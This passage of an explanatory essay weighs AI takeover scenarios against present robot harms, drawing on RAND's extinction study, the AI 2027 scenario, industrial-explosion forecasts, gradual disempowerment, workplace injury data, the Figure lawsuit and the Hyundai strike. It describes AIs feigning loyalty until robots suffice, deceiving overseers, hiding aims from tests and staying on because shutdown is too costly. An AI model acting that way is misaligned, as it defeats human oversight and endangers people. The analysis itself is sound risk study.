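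The estimate is rough. It assumes that good advice could close the gap between average and excellent firms, but part of that gap may come from better equipment. The paper calls itself a rough research note. But the stage it describes requires no progress in robotics, so it could come while robots are still bad at tasks like folding shirts.

Human helpers would be a weakness as well as a resource, since they can refuse, talk to the police or do the job badly. Gruetzemacher describes work at RAND, an American research organisation, that tries to exploit this weakness by securing other systems so well that even a superintelligent agent would have to rely on methods with a real chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

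A more serious limit on rogue machines is their lack of a support network. Dubber and Lazar point out that even an armed robot out of human control would need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and could do only limited damage without them. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. They worry more about military hacking agents aimed at electricity, fuel and water, because software can copy itself and keep attacking without those supplies. They think this danger could arrive well before superintelligence.

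### If the harm comes before the robots

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the bleakest version of the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't claim to know how, but they compare humanity to an amateur playing a top chess program, who can be confident of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

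A system that far ahead of people might develop its own physical tools, such as molecular machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, and would then not need humanoid robots. If this is right, the state of robotics in 2031 is no reason to feel safe, because the danger depends on how intelligent AI systems become.

One weakness of the chess comparison is that a chess program knows all the rules and can see the whole board, whereas anyone building a new kind of machine has to find out what works. That usually takes experiments, which require equipment and time. Davidson and Hadshar expect that some technologies won't advance much faster until there is far more physical infrastructure for running experiments. They expect atomic-scale machinery to come last, after robot factories, though they accept that AI might develop it sooner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a superintelligence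 could get by thinking and simulation alone. The pace of robotics hardly matters if it could get most of the way, but otherwise it would need laboratories and factories, and either people or robots to work in them.

An AI system could also do terrible harm with existing means, such as a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. But the people it killed would include those who keep it running. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND researchers as saying that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A system that needed to keep running to reach its aim would have a strong reason to wait.

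This gives people some protection, but only against systems that need to survive and that understand what their survival requires. It doesn't protect them from a person who uses AI as a weapon, or from what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate after its own government had fallen. Before capable robots exist, a catastrophe is therefore easier to imagine than a lasting takeover.

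### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND researchers had tested the most extreme outcome, human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set aside their scepticism and tried to work out how AI could cause it. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The collapse of society did not count as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

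They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found no plausible route to extinction.
- **Engineered pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but an AI system would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers couldn't say whether this was a likely route, and they couldn't rule it out.
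- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. A few hundred megatons would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear to them what part AI would play in bringing it about.

RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. The last requirement ties extinction to robotics. In the pandemic scenario, for instance, somebody or something would have to keep the data centres running while the AI system hunted for survivors.

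Vermeer concludes that extinction through AI would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could happen. He adds that someone might build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, which would help whatever the source of the threat.

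The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with requirements that people can check. But it considers extinction, which is a much stricter standard than loss of control. Humanity could lose control permanently without anyone dying, so the finding that nuclear war would leave survivors doesn't show that they would still be in control.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the RAND study by arguing that an AI system would have no need to hurry once it had control. It could order some people to act against others, as human rulers have done in many genocides. It could also force people to maintain it until it no longer needed them, which would weaken the requirement that it manage without human maintainers.

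The reply also reveals a gap in RAND's argument about motive. The team thought that heating the planet required a deliberate plan to cause extinction, partly because the AI system would have to hide its actions from people who could stop it. After a takeover it would have nobody to hide from, and extinction could be a side effect of some other project, such as covering the land with factories. However, the reply mostly assumes that people have already lost control, which is the step sceptics doubt, and most of the obstacles RAND identified come before that point.

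### If the AI system has to wait for robots

Other forecasters accept that AI would depend on human labour at first. In their scenarios, an AI system with the wrong aims cooperates until robots can replace the people it needs. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has one such ending. The United States and China, each afraid of falling behind, let AI systems design and run robot factories in special economic zones. The AI systems appear loyal, and the factories make everyone richer. By 2030 the robot economy can sustain itself, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

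In this version, when humans would lose control depends on when a robot economy develops, so the executives' point about clumsy robots is a real reason for reassurance. How long that reassurance would last depends on how quickly robots could multiply once they could build more robots.

Davidson and Hadshar, whose organisation Forethought studies the effects of advanced AI, call this process an industrial explosion. They expect it to follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Mental work is easier to automate than physical work because there is more data on how people do it, and a company can run millions of copies of a finished model at once. They think producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after someone had developed a perfect one.

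The feedback starts when robots can do every physical job needed to make more robots. Some would mine metal, others would make motors and chips, and others would build the factories. The authors think that with present physical technology and unlimited AI labour for the planning, the number of robots in such a system would double in on the order of a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

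Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from standard data on American industry. As Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* explains, he uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The agreement between the two methods gives the estimate some support, but both assume that machines can already do all the work, which is the assumption most in doubt.

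Suppose a million robots, with existing factories, can do every job involved in making more robots. Suppose also that AI does all the planning, no robot wears out, materials and energy never run short, and the first doubling takes a year. If robots never got easier to build, their number would double every year. But if experience made them cheaper and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The figure of three doublings is within Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five and matches their figure for the economy as a whole.

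| Millions of robots at the end of | Doubling every six years | Doubling every year | Doubling every year at first, then accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 1.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 4 | 1.6 | 16 | 32 |
| Year 5 | 1.8 | 32 | 256 |

The growth in the last column can't continue for long. Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, starting at three years, so the whole series adds up to six years, at which point the formula gives an infinite number of robots. In reality something would slow the growth first. Davidson and Hadshar think that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, partly because fruit flies, which have brains and build themselves from raw materials, can double their numbers in days. Unlike robots, though, fruit flies can reproduce without chip factories, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge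 that flies may be too simple to be a good guide.

In this example, the starting date affects the number of robots at the end of 2031 more than the learning curve does. If the process began in January 2028, there would be 32 million robots by then in the accelerating case and 16 million in the steady one. If it began in January 2030, there would be 4 million in both.

A start in 2028 looks very unlikely. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Even if makers reached that limit now, they would need two years to build the million robots in the example, and the robots would still have to be able to do all the jobs. Epoch AI expects the limit to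 rise, and other kinds of machine could do some of the work. But a self-sustaining robot economy by the end of 2031 would require several successive steps to go unusually fast.

An AI system might not need a robot to replace every human worker. It wouldn't have to feed, house or entertain anyone, so a much smaller economy might be enough to keep it running. The number of robots it would need is hard to estimate, but could be far smaller than the human workforce. It would still need robots that can do repairs such as fixing a turbine.

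### How much time people would have

A robot economy would be hard to hide, because factories take time to build and anyone could see them going up. If takeover had to wait for them, people would have years of warning. But most people might welcome the factories rather than see them as a threat. In *AI 2027* the factories bring wealth and military strength, and governments compete to build more of them. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect huge incentives to expand, because a country that led in AI and robots could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

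Software progress could leave much less time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that this depends on whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If it would, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers, who would produce the next doubling, and progress would sustain itself until it met some other limit. If quality improved by only 50%, each round would add less than the one before and the process would die down. Estimates from past research are consistent with either result, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the loop would sustain itself. In that case, AI could go from useful to far beyond human ability while governments were still discussing the previous model.

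RAND has also simulated a fast-moving crisis, in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with about 50 players in all, including current and former American officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

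The players had trouble because the right response depended on the culprit. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but if the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. In every run they also doubted whether the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, and they wanted a list of what to disconnect first.

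An exercise can't show that such an attack is likely. Smith and colleagues wrote the spread of the agents into the scenario, so when players called an effective response nearly impossible, they were partly reacting to what they had been told. The confusion over who was responsible is more convincing, because something like it happened a year later. OpenAI took about a week from the end of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents were probably to blame, even though it could examine them.

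People could still cut off an AI system as long as they ran most of what it would need to operate worldwide, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, production and power. But they depend on several of these too, and he warns that an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. An AI system could therefore keep running even if people were able to stop it, as long as stopping it would do them too much harm.

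### Losing control slowly

All of this assumes an AI system that works against people. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slow loss of human control that doesn't require one, which they call gradual disempowerment. Their argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people because they need them: companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, voting, refusing to fight or taking their money elsewhere.

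As AI does more of the work that people do now, companies and governments have less reason to heed them. A company that replaces its staff with AI can ignore a strike. If most tax revenue came from automated firms, a government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Oil states are a partial precedent, since rulers who can live off oil revenue often answer less to the people they govern. Each decision to hand another task to AI might be sensible, and any firm or country that refused might lose to one that didn't. Change in one institution could also speed up change in others. For example, rich automated firms could pay for the laws they preferred.

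This argument doesn't require machines to have motives, because competition between people drives the process. Nor does society's current dependence on people count against it, since the argument is that this dependence could disappear. Robots matter mainly in the later stages. A government might replace its clerks with software, but until machines could do the work of police and soldiers, it would still need people in those jobs, and they can refuse orders.

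There are good reasons to doubt this argument. People would keep their votes and property for much of the process, and could use them to tax automated firms or reserve some decisions for humans. Earlier machines displaced many workers without making governments indifferent to citizens, and some of the most automated countries are democracies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those machines replaced particular kinds of labour and people were still needed elsewhere. Whether AI will be different depends largely on how much human work it eventually replaces, which nobody knows.

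A gradual loss of control could still come soon or end abruptly. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) distinguish a quick, open takeover from a build-up of weaknesses that ends when something triggers a collapse. In a survey response in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment work expected AI to surpass humans across the board in roughly five years unless the world changed course. The researcher thought that complete disempowerment and extinction could follow, quickly or gradually, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not.

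That is one expert's judgement, and the survey answer doesn't include a supporting calculation. Five years also seems short for whole economies and states to stop needing people, given how long firms take to reorganise around new technology. A more modest version could easily begin by 2031, with officials and managers approving decisions they no longer understand well enough to reject. Gruetzemacher calls the later stages "slow capture", in which people lose the skills to run important systems themselves and then can't do without the AI, even if the off switch works.

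## The case for putting present harms first

Robots already injure and kill people at work, usually while their owners still have full control of them. Some critics, including safety engineers, trade unions and researchers who study policy for AI-controlled robots, think these harms deserve more attention than a takeover that may never happen. Talk of an apocalypse can hide these dangers. When an interviewer asks a robot maker whether the machines will take over, the company can easily say no, and it isn't asked about immediate risks, such as how far away people need to stand in case a robot falls over.

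People can put these harms first without thinking that a takeover is impossible. Perlo and colleagues discuss injuries, surveillance and job losses in the same paper as a possible coup. They argue that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover the new machines.

### Standing next to a walking robot

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, advises people in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) to stay at least 3 metres from a walking full-size humanoid robot. He was once much too close to Agility's Digit when it fell, and says he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

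The danger comes from how these robots balance. People have springy tendons that store energy at one step and return it at the next, but today's humanoids are stiff. When they start to tip, they use powerful motors to push themselves upright. If this works, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. But if the robot falls anyway, its legs may have nothing to push against, and the energy swings the metal limbs through the air at high speed, hitting anyone in the way.

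The fall itself also releases energy, equal to *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and *h* is the height its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, that is 70 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. A 5 kg weight would have to fall more than 12 metres to release as much. If the robot topples stiffly, like a pole 1.8 metres tall, the top of its head hits the floor at about 26 km/h.

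A person of the same weight releases as much energy by falling over, but people are softer than robots and tend to bend and put out their hands. A bystander also wouldn't absorb all 620 joules, since a robot that lands on someone's shoulder has fallen only partway. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what gravity contributes, and the energy from the motors is additional.

Small humanoids can give a false sense of safety. Brooks has walked within centimetres of half-size ones and felt quite safe, but he warns against assuming that bigger versions will be similar. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight. Brooks argues that the motors then need at least eight times as much energy to correct its balance. The increase could be greater, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which only quadruples. The bigger robot may therefore need proportionally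 thicker and heavier legs.

The energy of a fall grows even faster, because a bigger robot is heavier and its centre of mass falls further. Doubling the size multiplies that energy by 2⁴, or 16. The table applies both rules to three robots with identical proportions, though real robots don't scale this exactly.

| Height | Mass | Energy from the motors (smallest robot = 1) | Energy released by the fall |
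|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 9 kg | 1 | 39 J |
| 1.35 m | 30 kg | 3.4 | 195 J |
| 1.8 m | 70 kg | 8 | 620 J |

A reader of the essay asked why a falling robot couldn't just cut the power to its motors. Brooks replied that its limbs would already be moving fast, "like an axe falling on you", and that a heavy metal machine shouldn't be falling on people at all.

Another commenter, who seems to work for Agility, pointed out that factories can already keep a humanoid in a workcell, an enclosure that separates it from people. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for when an industrial robot would be safe enough to work outside one. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

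A workcell would prevent most of these injuries, but it would also remove much of the reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in places designed for people. A care robot can't help an old man out of bed from 3 metres away. Brooks doesn't expect anyone to certify two-legged robots for shared spaces until someone invents a much safer kind. He thinks many future "humanoids" will have wheels.

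### The injuries on record

Industrial robots have a much longer accident record than humanoids. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths from official records over those 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was stationary. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, often to clear a jam, clean a sensor or find a fault. In one case that government investigators examined, a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

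Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the American workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. For South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. The American figure covers only severe injuries, so the two counts don't show that Korean robots are more dangerous.

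Layne's figures also partly support the executives. American deaths hardly rose, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Installations in America may have grown more slowly, but the figures fit Playter's claim that people learn to make machines safe. But for traditional robots, Layne mainly advises keeping people out of the robot's cage and shutting off its power completely before anyone goes in, which doesn't help much with a robot that is supposed to work beside people.

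AI control could also cause new kinds of accident. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't understand that the glass will slide off. They also imagine a group of robots that get stuck and run people over while trying to free themselves. Neither accident requires a broken part, so an inspector who checked only the motors and brakes could miss the problem.

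It is harder to establish whether a humanoid has ever killed anyone. According to the Arabic news report on humanoids losing control, nobody had recorded a death, but official records would not reliably show one. Layne's data end in 2017, and most of the deaths appear to involve traditional industrial robots. NIOSH, the American government's workplace safety research institute, warned in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (2019) that no standard codes existed for robot injuries and that injuries involving newer robots were poorly documented.

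Few people have had the chance to be hurt by humanoid robots. Scientific American notes that most humanoids are still learning in simulators or with teleoperators. With so few people near them, humanoids could have a clean safety record even if they were dangerous.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer, was head of product safety at Figure, the humanoid robot company run by Brett Adcock, until it dismissed him. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

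*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to the suit, a robot also gashed a refrigerator door, although news reports give different depths for the gash.

Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to a statement to the broadcaster CNBC that Kalil quotes in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

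A complaint gives only one side of a dispute, and an employee who has lost his job may have a grudge. His claim about the robot's strength is the least surprising, since any machine that can do heavy work can probably hurt someone. The more serious claim is that Figure knew about the danger and rejected ways to reduce it. Emails and test results could settle that, but outsiders can't normally see them. The company was under pressure to deliver. Two months before the suit, investors had valued it at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024.

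### Intruders and cameras

Researchers have got AI-driven robots to accept harmful tasks, as Perlo and colleagues recount. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in commercial robots, including the humanoid that Shelton described to the US Senate. In both cases the danger is that the wrong person controls the robot.

A home robot can also threaten privacy when nobody has tampered with it. It needs cameras to fetch a cup and a microphone to take spoken requests, and it may also have touch sensors. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot can follow people from room to room, whereas a security camera watches one spot. The robot's maker could use the recordings to work out a family's habits and preferences, or to train future models, without the informed consent of everyone recorded. Guests, for example, probably haven't read the terms the owner may have accepted.

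It's hard to avoid this and still use the robot. A laptop still works with tape over its camera, but a humanoid needs its cameras to wash the dishes. If its planner runs on a remote server, at least some of what the cameras record has to leave the house. If the robot gets stuck and a teleoperator takes over, a stranger sees the kitchen. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep the recordings, because video of robots working in thousands of real homes would ease the shortage of training data that McMaster describes.

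Perlo and colleagues fear worse uses. A government or company with access to the recordings could track people day and night and use what it learned to suppress dissent. They also warn that household robots could spread their developers' views. These warnings concern what the technology makes possible, so they are weaker evidence of present harm than the accident reports.

### The dispute at Hyundai

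For unions, the main danger is to jobs. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, unveiled the production version of the Atlas humanoid. It planned to start using the robots in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, and later at its other factories. Investors welcomed the plan, and Hyundai's shares rose to record highs.

Hyundai Motor's South Korean union warned of "employment shocks" and said that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement, in a letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). According to The Asia Business Daily, the union also calculated that three workers who earn 100 million won each cost 300 million won a year, while a robot costs only its maintenance once the company has bought it. This comparison leaves out the purchase price and assumes that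 Atlas can do the work, but Hyundai's accountants are presumably making a similar one more carefully.

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that by late June the union was ready to threaten to strike to win job protections. Partial strikes followed in July. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first ever strike* presents this as the union's first strike against humanoid robots, but that slightly oversimplifies the dispute because the union was also demanding higher bonuses and a later retirement age.

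On 21 August the workers held their first full-day strike in a decade. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* reports that the strikes totaled 60 hours and cites industry estimates that they stopped Hyundai from making about 55,200 vehicles.

The deal that ended the dispute did more for workers' pay than for their control. The union valued it at 40.84 million won per member for the year, and Hyundai promised to hire 500 workers. On robots, the two sides agreed only to discuss jobs when the company rolls out new businesses, according to *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes* by Reuters, which saw the agreement. Korea JoongAng Daily adds that they promised to share progress on new technology openly and accepted the need for robots to stay competitive. The reported terms don't include the veto the union claimed in January.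 About 61.5 per cent of those who voted approved the deal, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports.

The union was striking over a forecast, since Atlas wasn't due on the production line until 2028. Fear of a robot takeover also rests on a forecast, but the union's fear has much better evidence behind it. Hyundai has announced where and when it plans to use Atlas, and Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that earlier robots could reduce employment.

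The strike also illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. The union has good reason to seek firm guarantees before 2028, while Hyundai still can't build cars without the union's members. A promise of further talks may not be worth much once the robots are in place.

### Whether injuries and takeover are separate problems

An injury record is very weak evidence about whether an AI takeover is coming. In a typical case from Layne's count, a machine moved while someone was servicing it. A hundred times as many of these accidents would be a scandal, but wouldn't show whether an AI system would seek power or could keep it.

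The two risks could even move in opposite directions. A clumsy robot is more likely to hit someone but less likely to be able to repair a power station. As robots become more skilful, they might injure fewer people while becoming more useful to anyone, human or AI, who wanted to seize power. Fewer accidents would then benefit factory workers without making a takeover any less likely.

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that robots are safe, either. None of the 41 deaths that Layne found involved a robot uprising. Even if Huang is right that there is zero chance of the world ending in 2030, a 70 kg robot would still release 620 joules when it fell over.

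Inspectors can estimate the risk of an amputated finger by counting cases, but a permanent loss of control would happen at most once, so they can't estimate its risk that way.

The two problems do share some causes. Suppose Gruendel is right that Figure put speed ahead of safety. A company with that attitude might also send a new AI model to its whole fleet before testing how the model behaves when a customer's instructions conflict with its safety rules. Weak security is another shared cause, because a flaw that lets a burglar take over one robot might let an AI agent take over thousands.

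Some precautions therefore help with both problems, though others help with only one.

| Precaution | Effect on injuries and misuse | Effect on the risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cages, padding and lighter limbs | Prevent many injuries | Almost none |
| Independent tests before sale | Catch robots that fall or hit too hard | Might catch unwanted aims, unless the AI system hides them |
| Better security | Keeps out burglars and spies | Makes it harder for an AI agent to seize robots |
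| Public reports of accidents and near misses | Help buyers and inspectors find dangerous models | Might reveal robots that act against instructions |
| Limits on training more capable AI models | Little immediate effect | Could reduce it at the source |

Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification, which could help prevent both injuries and a robot takeover. They also want clearer rules about who pays for damage, for instance when a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. These rules would work better against injuries than against a takeover. Having to compensate an injured patient might make a company more careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and the courts that enforce payment might no longer exist.

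### Does attention to small harms crowd out a large one?

People who fear a takeover can reply that putting present harms first gets the priorities backwards. Layne's figures imply about 1.6 robot-related deaths a year in the United States. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that AI systems would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, that would average 8,000 deaths a year, or 5,000 times as many. Including robot-related deaths in other countries would narrow the gap, but probably not by much, and people who warn of takeover generally think the risk is far higher than one in a million.

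People who put catastrophic risks first can argue that ordinary injuries already have people working on them. A worker who loses a finger can complain to a union, an inspector or a lawyer, but future victims of a catastrophe can't, so governments can neglect them more easily.

A narrow focus on injuries could also create false confidence. A robot might pass every speed and force test and go on sale with a safety certificate, even though nobody has examined the AI model that plans its actions. Lawmakers might then believe they had dealt with robot safety.

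This last point is a good one, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Nobody knows whether one in a million is too high or too low, and a similar sum could justify neglecting almost any ordinary harm for the sake of an imaginable disaster. The sum also leaves out how much good each hour of work would do. Engineers know how to stop a forklift from restarting while someone clears debris from it, but researchers don't agree on how to control a superintelligence, so an hour spent on the smaller problem can do more good.

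People may not have to choose between reducing present harms and preventing a robot takeover. The engineer who designs a guard for a robot arm would probably not otherwise be studying deceptive AI models, and the strike by Hyundai's workers didn't delay any research on takeover. Attention is scarcer in parliaments and newspapers. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between amputated fingers and the risk of extinction, including what happens when a company updates a million robots overnight. But that committee has reason to hold a second hearing rather than dismiss either danger as imaginary.

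Robots will almost certainly injure people between now and the end of 2031, whereas a takeover in that period is very uncertain at best. This is a strong reason to put present harms first when writing safety rules for robots already on sale, but a weaker reason to delay research on controlling advanced AI. That research may take many years and would be of little use if it started only after people had lost control.

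## Whether robots can do the physical work

Before an AI system could do without people, robots would have to take over the repairs, and many roboticists think that is decades away. Some evidence of this comes from a debate at the IROS conference in Hangzhou, China, in October 2025 on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. AIhub's *What's coming up at #IROS2025* (2025) lists the head of Unitree among the speakers. Kenneth Goldberg, who moderated, later co-wrote an article about the session for the journal *Science Robotics*. About 3,000 people voted. According to Nautilus, which interviewed Goldberg, 80 per cent voted no before the debate and 90 per cent at the end.

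The opening vote is the better guide to what roboticists think of the machines. Goldberg attributes the later swing mainly to Andra Keay of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, who pointed out that American unemployment has stayed roughly level through the arrival of the car, the television and the computer. That may be a good reason to expect people to keep finding work, but it has no bearing on whether robots can do physical work such as rewiring a house. Many of the voters may also have been new to the field, since more than half of the 8,004 participants at the whole conference were students, according to Han, Guo and Wang (2026) in *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*. Still, anyone who doubts that humanoids will replace most workers by 2050 must also doubt that they will do so by 2031.

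Tamim Asfour of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who also spoke in the debate, thinks 2050 is achievable. Asfour (2026), in *Humanoid Robots*, expects humanoids to move into warehouses, factories and elder care by 2035, then into shops, hotels and delivery between 2035 and 2045, and finally into construction, maintenance and healthcare between 2045 and 2050. These dates depend on researchers first solving several hard problems, including manipulation (handling objects). Even on this optimistic timeline, maintenance work comes more than a decade after the end of the near term.

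Other experienced roboticists are more optimistic. Gill Pratt designed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American contest for disaster-response robots that began in 2012 and became famous for robots falling over. An IEEE Spectrum article from April 2026, excerpted in Climateer Invest's *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026), reports his view that the moment for humanoids has finally come because their brains have caught up.

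### Hands that can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who warns people to keep away from humanoids' legs, is even more pessimistic about their hands. When he wrote his essay in 2025, Figure and Tesla had both said they would train their robots on video of people doing chores. Brooks thinks this training can't produce dexterity, because a camera doesn't record touch.

He illustrates the point with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetic in her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. She can still see everything and feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

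The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of these detect the faint vibration of an object that has begun to slip. Other receptors, in the muscles and tendons, sense stretch and tension. Almost none of this information is visible on video. Someone opening a jar looks much the same whether the lid is loose or stiff, even though the hand has to apply quite different forces.

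Brooks accepts that AI has learned to handle speech, images and text in ways engineers couldn't program by hand, but he argues that it didn't learn from raw data. Speech systems break sound into frequency bands using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over a wire. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, a design that goes back to studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to store language. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch, so engineers don't yet know what data a learning system for hands should receive.

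He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. A learned policy maps current sensor readings directly to actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan, such as "loosen the lid, then lift it", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The hardware is another obstacle. The most common robot hand is still a mid-1960s design with two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and he describes as "pure fantasy thinking" the idea that humanoids will take over people's manual jobs within decades.

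Brooks has a stake in this, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, but it has a gap. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, which suggests that sight and a cruder sense of force can partly replace touch, although she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and a robot doesn't. Taking four times as long also might not matter much for a machine that can work all night.

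### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg agrees with Brooks about dexterity but describes the problem in terms of the amount of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images that developers use to train large models. He uses a conversion from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes AI models for robots.

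Goldberg doesn't show the conversion, but the size of the figure is easy to check for text. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or roughly 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years.

Unlike chatbots, robots need data that pairs video with the commands that moved their motors. The largest such collection that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many robots working in parallel had recorded in a little under a year. At that rate, robots would take 100,000 years to gather as much data as chatbots have.

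He doesn't mean this as a forecast. He expects general-purpose robots eventually, and in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he said only that they won't arrive in the next two, five or even ten years. The calculation depends heavily on how fast the data grow. If the total doubled every year from 2025, it would reach 100,000 years in about 2042. If it tripled every year, it would reach that in 2036, and if it grew tenfold, in 2030. The gap could therefore close within a few years if companies spent enough money.

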